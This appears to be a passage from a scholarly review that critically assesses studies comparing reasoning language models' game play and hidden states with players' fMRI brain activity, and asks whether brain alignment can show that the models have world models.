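Without their earlier reasoning, all eight models won between 13% and 31% of levels. The weakest model had won only 11% with that reasoning, so its win rate rose, although Botos and colleagues describe a uniform collapse in performance. Keeping earlier reasoning may help only models that already reason fairly well.

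For the stronger models, this is good evidence that written reasoning affects later moves, as the use condition for a world model requires. Preserving a model's reasoning also raised scores in ARC-AGI-3. But Botos and colleagues removed everything in the notes, including rules, plans and half-finished calculations. Losing an unfinished plan may have hurt performance as much as losing a theory of how the game worked. An experiment could separate these two effects by deleting only the sentences that state rules, or by replacing a correct rule with a false one.

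The models also tended to repeat a winning route, including its unnecessary moves, while people shortened theirs. Botos and colleagues call this a gap between discovery and execution.

The models' repetition of a winning route is weak evidence that they couldn't have planned a better one. Repetition may be sensible under these rules, because a model needed two consecutive wins to advance and a route that has just worked is a safe choice if nothing in the level moves at random. The model could also copy the successful moves from its input. Still, repetition looks like a failure to plan, since a system with a good transition function could easily find the shorter route. People had different incentives, since a level restarted until the minute was up and a cash bonus depended on their best winning score on one randomly chosen level.

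### Predicting the players' brain activity

For the brain comparison, the models read the recorded games without generating any text. Botos and colleagues used seven of the eight models because Qwen3.5-397B was too expensive to run.

All seven reasoning models predicted brain activity better than the DDQN, EfficientZero or EMPA's theory vectors in every region. In visual cortex, the correlation *r* reached about 0.07 to 0.10 for the best reasoning models, compared with less than 0.015 for EfficientZero, the best of the three baselines. The best reasoning models therefore explained about 0.5% to 1% of the variance there, and EfficientZero explained less than 0.03%. Scores were lower in frontal, parietal and motor cortex and in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in learning from reward, but the reasoning models' scores were still roughly ten times as high as the baselines'.

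An earlier abstract from the same team, *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, reports a similar gap. Botos, Kumar and colleagues tested a single reasoning model in the regions that earlier work had linked to theories of the game, and it outperformed both the model-free and the model-based agents by about an order of magnitude. If explicit rules mattered most for predicting those regions, EMPA should have had its best chance there.

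The lead does not depend on the choice of players or on the more complex parts of the analysis. Three of the Qwen models scored about as well on the 11 people whom Botos and colleagues had left out of the main brain analysis as on those they had included, with no significant difference in any of 18 comparisons. The lead also remained when they removed the regressors for key presses, game, level and time, and used ordinary ridge regression for one of the models.

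The trained Qwen models scored more than six times as high as their untrained copies, so training accounts for most of their score. But the untrained copies did about as well as DDQN and EfficientZero, which had trained on these games. Those two baselines were therefore very weak, and beating them tenfold is much less impressive than it sounds. The comparison with the untrained copies is more informative because it keeps the architecture and input the same.

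Early to middle layers of the reasoning models usually predicted visual regions of the brain best, while later layers usually predicted frontal and parietal regions best. In the Super Mario study, by contrast, different networks had produced nearly identical maps of the brain. The pattern across layers might mean that the models, like the brain, move from simple features of the scene to more abstract ones. But Botos and colleagues rescaled the scores within each region to display the pattern, which hides how large the differences between layers are.

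### Why the scores may reflect only the current state

Botos and colleagues found that changing what a model knew about the game had little effect on how well its hidden states predicted brain activity. They varied the prompt from minimal guidance to an "oracle" prompt that supplied the rules, and the scores hardly changed. They also cut the history of earlier states that Qwen3.5-27B received. Its scores stayed almost the same with half the history and fell only slightly with a tenth of it. If the hidden states contained a theory of the game that helped to predict brain activity, these changes should have affected the scores more.

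Timing did matter, since shuffling the hidden states lowered the scores. Botos and colleagues concluded that the alignment reflects how the models represent the current game state given recent events, rather than learning or planning.

This is the most plausible reading, though the tests would probably have missed some effects of knowledge. The rules stay the same throughout a game. If reading them shifts all the hidden states in that game by the same amount, the regressors for game and level will absorb the shift. The rules could therefore improve predictions only by changing how the model represents particular moments, for example by marking a nearby square as dangerous.

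Supplying the rules might also make a model less like the player. On the first level, a person doesn't yet know which square is deadly, so a model given this information could predict the person's brain activity less accurately. On later levels, the same information might improve the prediction. An average over all levels could then show no change even if the rules had affected the hidden states throughout.

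The history test has a similar weakness. Before fitting the regression, Botos and colleagues filtered out changes in brain activity slower than about 128 seconds, which is standard practice because scanners drift. A player's knowledge of a game also builds up over minutes, so the filter might have removed much of the activity that depended on this knowledge, leaving little for a longer history to predict.

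The main reason to doubt that the hidden states reflect planning is that Botos and colleagues recorded them at the end of the input, before the model began its reasoning. The model doesn't need to have chosen a move at that point, whereas a chess network that chooses its move in a single pass must do any planning within its layers. The reasoning model may have begun to form a plan anyway, but the researchers did not probe for one.

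The models played well when they could write out their reasoning and reread it later, but the hidden states that predicted brain activity came from inputs without this reasoning. With similar inputs, the models won at most 31% of levels. Even that figure may overstate how well they could play from the recorded hidden states alone, because the recording stopped before the model wrote anything. The high solve rates are therefore not evidence that these hidden states contain a good model of the game.

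### The best player and the best predictor

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best in all six groups of regions, ahead of much larger models from both families. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. At playing the games, it ranked joint sixth of the eight models in the appendix table. DeepSeek V3.2, which won the most levels, was one of the two models that consistently predicted brain activity less well than the rest.

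Yet Botos and colleagues also report that models that played more like people tended to predict brain activity better. These findings are compatible because their measure of human-like play depends on how closely a model's discovery times match people's. A model can score lower on this measure by solving levels too quickly, while levels it never solves don't reduce its score.

The comparison has one point per model, and the models differ in training data, size and architecture, any of which could affect both scores. It therefore doesn't establish that the same representations make a model both play and process the game like a person. If the comparison includes the reinforcement-learning agents, which are far from people on both measures, they could produce an upward trend even with no relationship among the reasoning models. A stronger test would follow a single model through training and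 check whether its play and its brain scores became more human-like together.

Within the Qwen family, larger models generally won more levels, but their brain scores did not rise steadily with the number of parameters. Botos and colleagues compare this to research on object recognition, in which better-performing networks eventually stopped being better predictors of the brain. A simpler explanation is that even a small language model can probably represent a short list of coloured objects quite well, so extra capacity would mainly help with the reasoning that comes afterwards.

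### Text input and visual cortex

The reasoning models received only text, but their highest scores were in the parts of the brain that process vision. Botos and colleagues call it puzzling that models "trained purely on text" did so much better there than agents trained on the game grids.

That description doesn't fit the Qwen models. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.5-35b-a3b* describes the best-aligned model as a native vision-language model that accepts text, images and video. According to Alibaba (2026), the Qwen3.5 series was trained on trillions of vision-language tokens, and Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* reports that its developers combined text and vision early in pretraining. Training images could therefore have partly shaped a Qwen model's representation of "a green object at (8, 2)", even when the model receives only text.

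Training on images is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3.2, a text model, also outperformed every baseline. Botos and colleagues suggest that language itself contains much of the structure of perception. They cite evidence that text can substitute for people's judgements of how similar things look or sound, and that language activates much of the brain, including visual areas. They also argue that reasoning models, like people, start a new game with broad prior knowledge, whereas the reinforcement learners start with none.

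The input may matter at least as much. The games consist of coloured squares on a grid, so a list of colours and positions describes nearly everything on the screen. Visual cortex responds to where things are, how many there are and whether they have just moved. A hidden state that summarises the list would contain some of this information even if the model had not learned how the game works. The random copies received the same list and did badly, but a random network may scramble coordinates so thoroughly that a linear regression can't recover them. Learning to process numbers and lists might explain much of the improvement from training.

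The controls do not rule this out, because the extra regressors did not account for simple visual features, such as how many objects were on the screen or how much had changed since the last frame. A plain table of object positions might therefore predict visual cortex activity as well as Qwen did, much as the emulator's memory predicted some of the Super Mario players' brain activity.

### What the EMPA baseline leaves out

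EMPA is built with a transition function, so it should be the most revealing comparison for a study of world models. But Botos and colleagues used only its theory vectors, to be consistent with Tomov and colleagues. These vectors leave out object positions and EMPA's plans.

When a player in Bait stops at a hole and goes to fetch a box, the theory vector stays the same, but the list given to a reasoning model changes with every step. The list therefore gives a regression much more variation to use in predicting brain activity from moment to moment, even if the player's brain is using exactly the theory that EMPA inferred.

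Botos and colleagues say the reasoning models' scores come from representing the current state, which the theory vectors don't do. The tenfold gap is therefore not evidence that people's brains work more like a reasoning model than like an agent with explicit rules. A version of EMPA that supplied the objects' positions and the simulated results of possible moves might score much higher.

EfficientZero is a fairer test in this respect, because Botos and colleagues recorded the hidden states of its transition function as well as those of the network that encodes the screen. It still scored far below the reasoning models. But it had learned each game from scratch, and no untrained copy was available for comparison, so it is unclear how much of even its small score came from learning the game.

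## What brain alignment adds to behaviour, and what it cannot show

Reasoning models predict players' brain activity much better than EfficientZero does, although EfficientZero is the one with a separate part for learning transitions. Such results could still be evidence of a world model in the reasoning models if the following argument holds:

1. People use an internal model of the game when they play.
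2. Their brain activity carries traces of that model.
3. A network's hidden states predict that brain activity.
4. The network therefore shares some of the model's structure.

Oota and colleagues similarly say they want to find out whether a network's representations relate to those that people use during play. Neither they nor Botos and colleagues conclude that their networks have world models, which is wise because the argument for that conclusion has a gap.

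### Traces of a player's model

People almost certainly use some internal model in these games. They work out unfamiliar rules within minutes, and after a first win they need a median of only 32 steps to win the same level again, as you would expect if they knew the rules and could plan a shorter route. But they probably don't use it all the time. Walking down a corridor takes no planning, dodging a creature may be a reflex, and a player who never solves a level may have the wrong model. Researchers fit an encoding model to all these moments together.

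The player's model must also produce activity that a scanner can record. If the model depends on differences between neighbouring neurons, a voxel will average them out. The most direct evidence of such activity comes from EMPA's theory vectors, whose average correlation with brain activity was below 0.01 in every region.

The larger problem is that a network may predict brain activity that doesn't reflect the player's model of the game. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the picture on the screen accounts for 2% of the variance in some voxel and the player's predictions account for a separate 0.2%. A network that captures half of the picture's effect and none of the predictions explains 1% of the variance, so its *r* is 0.1. A network that captures the predictions perfectly and nothing else explains 0.2%, so its *r* is about 0.045. The first network scores more than twice as high even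 though it captures none of the player's predictions.

### What alignment can add

Brain recordings are most useful when two systems would play alike but represent different things as they play. In Mental-Pong, for example, recordings from monkeys' neurons suggested that the monkeys tracked the ball the whole time it was hidden, which the paddle's final position could not have shown.

Brain recordings can also distinguish networks with similar overall alignment. Oota and colleagues found no significant difference in overall alignment between the VLM Qwen2.5-VL and the action model UI-TARS. The two models differed when the study compared the action prompt with the reasoning prompt, which asked for an analysis before a recommended move. For the VLM, 12.4% of the explained variance was unique to the action prompt and 9.5% to the reasoning prompt. For the action model, the figures were 25.6%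 and −8.2%. A second action model, OS-Atlas-Pro, also had more variance unique to the action prompt, although its share for the reasoning prompt was slightly positive.

This suggests that training on software and games changes how a network's hidden states depend on the prompt. It is less clearly evidence about world models, because both prompts asked for a move, and a policy that picks moves without predicting their results could show the same pattern. Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS also come from different versions of Qwen, so action training was not the only difference between them. Oota and colleagues did not have the networks play the games, so the difference might have been just as visible in behaviour.

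Alignment can also be measured separately for each brain region. When Oota and colleagues added a text prompt to the game frames, alignment rose more in frontal, parietal and motor-planning regions than in early visual cortex. The difference was 0.012 for the VLM and 0.020 for the action model. They suggest that prompts improve representations related to goals, planning and decision-making.

The regression did not account for key presses, so an action model that tends to choose the key the player is pressing could predict activity in motor regions without having a plan. Results from one of the study's control prompts suggest this simpler explanation. When asked only to name a key, without giving a reason, the action model had an alignment of about 0.055, slightly higher than with either main prompt. The VLM's alignment with the same control prompt was only about 0.029.

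Frontal regions are active during many demanding tasks, so predicting their activity well does not show that a model plans. In the Super Mario study, even an untrained network produced nearly the same brain map as the trained ones. A reversal between regions would be more convincing, for example if object positions predicted activity in visual cortex better than the results of possible moves did, while the results of possible moves predicted activity in frontal cortex better. Differences in signal quality between regions could not easily produce that pattern, because both sets of features predict the same noisy signal in each region.

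### Simple features can produce high scores

Research on language shows that a high brain-alignment score can be misleading. An influential study found that GPT2-XL, an older language model, predicted all the explainable variance in one set of brain recordings, and suggested on that basis that the brain may also be built to predict the next word. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets from that study, concentrating on two fMRI experiments in which people read short passages.

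The earlier analysis had put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test data. Feghhi and colleagues built features with no linguistic content that recorded only which passage a scan came from and how close together scans were in time. On that split, these features outperformed GPT2-XL and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments.

With whole passages held out instead, an untrained copy of GPT2-XL explained no variance beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage already explained. Those two features, plus a vector for each word that is the same in every context, accounted for 81% and 90% of the variance that the trained network explained.

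Both studies of foundation models in games hold out blocks of play, so they avoid the worst of this. But games have their own versions of sentence length, such as the number of objects on the screen or the time since the player last died. Researchers could measure how much these features matter in the same way, by calculating the share of a network's score that they account for:

share = 1 − [*R*²(simple and network) − *R*²(simple)] / *R*²(network)

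Suppose a network explains 0.010 of the variance, a plain table of object positions explains 0.008, and the two together explain 0.011. The network then explains only 0.003 beyond what the table explains. That is 30% of the network's score, and the table accounts for the other 70%.

Harel, Paugam and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, used the Super Mario recordings to predict brain activity from a trained agent, an untrained copy and the console's raw memory, with 3,872 features each. Each explained roughly 30% of the variance in the brain networks it predicted best. The trained agent did slightly better, but for most players and models, moving to two new levels changed the score more than switching models did.

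One reply is that these controls don't explain all of the alignment. When Feghhi and colleagues added word senses and sentence structure, the share they could account for rose to 90% and 98%, so context did contribute a little. They also acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features may be larger in datasets with more recordings per person. And if a table of object positions explains a network's alignment, the network presumably still encodes those positions. That counts towards the encoding condition for a world model, though a probe could establish it more easily.

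Game identity is harder to rule out as an explanation, because both studies fitted and tested their encoding models on the same games. A stricter test would leave out a whole game, for example by fitting an encoding model on Bait, Chase and Helper and testing it on Zelda. If the model still predicted brain activity, it could not be relying on features that merely identify the game.

### Useful features and wrong mechanisms

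A network may also predict brain activity because its features are useful for many tasks. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) examined this using brain recordings from five people who each listened to about five hours of stories. It compared 97 sets of features from language models, translation systems and other language software. The better a set of features predicted the next word, the better it predicted brain activity (*r* = 0.847).

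This pattern doesn't establish that the brain predicts upcoming words, although other researchers had taken it as evidence for that. Brain scores also rose with how well a set of features could be turned into the other sets, and into features from a system that translates English into German. The German result doesn't imply that the listeners were translating the stories.

Antonello and Huth also found that a language model's late layers were the best at predicting the next word, yet explained less brain activity than the middle layers in nearly every voxel. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Mandarin, English and French. Brain scores were robust in all three languages, but how surprising the words were did not explain why some layers scored higher than others.

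The same problem affects the finding by Botos and colleagues that models that play more like people also tend to predict brain activity better. Generally useful features could improve both scores without a world model. A world model may be part of what makes the features useful, but showing that would take other evidence. Antonello and Huth similarly accept that the brain may well predict words, and argue only that this kind of evidence can't establish that it does.

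*System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether brain scores identify the right mechanism when it is among the candidates. It replaced the brain with image-recognition networks of known design and predicted each network's activations from those of six candidates, one of which had the same design as the target. The matching design usually scored highest. But for some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, a recurrent network called CORnet-S scored higher, even though the recordings contained no noise. A researcher who trusted the score would have wrongly inferred that the target had recurrent connections.

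In the same study, one network, AlexNet, predicted recordings from macaque visual cortex at least as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Even a perfect model of the brain may therefore score hardly any higher than AlexNet by this method.

Han and colleagues also offer an optimistic reading, since the method was right about most layers and did better with realistic images than with textures and noise. Another reply, specific to world models, is that networks with different designs can represent the same rules, much as Craik's tide predictor imitated the sea with pulleys. A score that cannot distinguish two designs might therefore still show that they share a model of the game.

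Brain alignment might not, however, distinguish a world model from a shortcut. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit the researchers knew. An automated search found models that were extremely accurate on ordinary test data but failed on new kinds of stimuli, because they relied on statistical shortcuts. The search recovered the mechanism once the researchers gave it information about the circuit's structure. Nobody has comparable information about how the human brain represents the rules of Bait.

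### Correct models that look unhuman

Brain alignment measures resemblance to people, and people's models are often wrong. A network that correctly represented which squares were deadly from the start might therefore predict a beginner's brain activity less well than one that made the beginner's mistakes. A planner that searched thousands of moves ahead would also have a world model, but it might choose its moves very differently from a person.

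*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that models should match both people's behaviour and their internal representations, as closely as the reliability of the recordings allows. Requiring both would rule out a network that resembles the brain but can't play. This is a sensible standard for a model of the human brain, but it doesn't test for world models, because a network whose world model was correct but unlike a person's would fail. Researchers also can't apply it fully to the existing game recordings, which have no noise ceiling.

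Low alignment is therefore weak evidence against a world model. Shared errors could be better evidence for one than shared successes, provided the errors are about the game's rules rather than what is on the screen. If a network and a player both treat a deadly square as safe, the correct state of the game can't explain why they agree.

### How much a score should change one's mind

Feghhi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bowers and colleagues on the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition. A severe test is one a network would probably fail if it lacked the ability in question. By Bayes' rule, other things being equal, passing such a test is stronger evidence of the ability than passing a test that a network without it could easily pass.

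Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that a network has a world model of a certain game. If it does, its hidden states have a 95% chance of predicting players' brain activity better than those of an untrained copy. If it doesn't, the chance is still 85%, because encoding the screen well is usually enough. When the network passes, the probability that it has a world model becomes

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 0.32

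The table compares this with a stricter test of whether features that encode the results of possible moves improve the prediction when the regression already includes the current state and a control for generic features.

| Result | Chance with a world model | Chance without one | Probability of a world model, starting from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beats the untrained copy | 95% | 85% | 32% |
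| Does not beat it | 5% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Results of moves improve the prediction | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| Results of moves do not improve it | 50% | 90% | 19% |

With these numbers, a network with a world model is less likely to pass the severe test than the easy one, but passing the severe test is far stronger evidence that it has one. Repeating the easy test in more people or more brain regions would not help much, because a network that only encoded the screen would pass again.

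The conclusion depends most on the figure of 85%. Two results suggest that it should be high. Botos and colleagues found that alignment hardly depended on giving the model the rules or a long history, and Harel and colleagues predicted brain activity from a console's memory. Someone who still thinks that encoding the screen rarely produces alignment would choose a lower figure and learn more from a positive result.

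### Experiments that would help

Botos and colleagues suggest having players watch recordings of their own games to estimate a noise ceiling. These viewings could also help separate perception from planning. A researcher could subtract a player's brain activity while watching a game from their activity while playing it. Because the screens are identical, much of the response to the picture should cancel out. If a network's hidden states still predicted the remaining activity after accounting for key presses, vision would be a less likely explanation for the match. However, people may also predict what will happen next while they watch, and that activity would cancel out too.

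Botos and colleagues also recommend using pairs of games that differ in only one of the demands they place on players. For example, one version of a game could show players all the rules from the start, so that they would have to plan but not discover anything.

Such pairs could also separate a representation of the current state from a prediction. For example, two games could have the same layouts and colours, but a blue square would chase the player in one and flee in the other. Players who know the rules should then expect different things from the same screen. A network that encoded only the screen would produce the same hidden state in both games, but one that had learned the rules from earlier moves might not. If its hidden states differed, a researcher could check whether that difference predicted the difference in brain activity.

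Changing a rule mid-game, which never happens in the existing recordings, would test the same thing over time. A safe square could become deadly while looking the same. Players would discover the change at different moments, which would help separate what they had learned from how long they had been playing. If a network's hidden states shifted when it was given the evidence each player saw, and this shift predicted when that player's brain activity changed, the picture on the screen could not easily explain the match. The rules would have to change fairly often, because the standard filtering removes signal changes slower than about two minutes. Botos and colleagues also suggest asking players after the scan which rules they had discovered, and when.

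A more direct approach is to build features that encode predicted next states, using a network's own forecasts or a simulator like EMPA's, but research on language again suggests caution. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026) discusses a study by Schönmann and colleagues on brain activity that seems to encode words before people hear them. This apparent prediction may arise from the structure of language, because each word is statistically related to those before it. The problem is worse in games, because the next screen is usually almost identical to the current one, so features of the next state would predict brain activity even if the player never looked ahead.

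One way to avoid this problem is to predict brain activity from the results of moves that the player considered but didn't make, which never appeared on the screen. These results still depend on the current state, so the experiment would need a control simulator with the wrong rules. In the key-and-door grid, the control might make keys deadly and have doors open by themselves. If the results under the true rules predicted brain activity better than the results under the false rules, the advantage would probably come from the rules.

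Researchers could also record networks while they reason about the game. Botos and colleagues expect this to capture learning and planning that their method misses, but a model that plays the game itself soon makes different moves from the player. Alignment also depends on what researchers record. When Oota and colleagues let Qwen3.5 reason about the players' screens, the hidden state at the end of its reasoning had an alignment of 0.012, compared with 0.036 for the average over the whole chain of thought.

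Before scanning anyone, researchers could test the method on artificial players, as Han and colleagues did with vision. Some players would plan with a transition function and others would follow learned reflexes. The researchers would record the players' internal states, add the delay, blur and noise of fMRI, and check whether networks with known world models aligned better with the planners. If the method couldn't detect a world model in this test, it would be unlikely to detect one in people.

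None of these experiments would show that the network uses what it shares with the brain to choose its moves. To test that, researchers would have to alter the part of the hidden states that predicts brain activity and see whether the network then chooses different moves.
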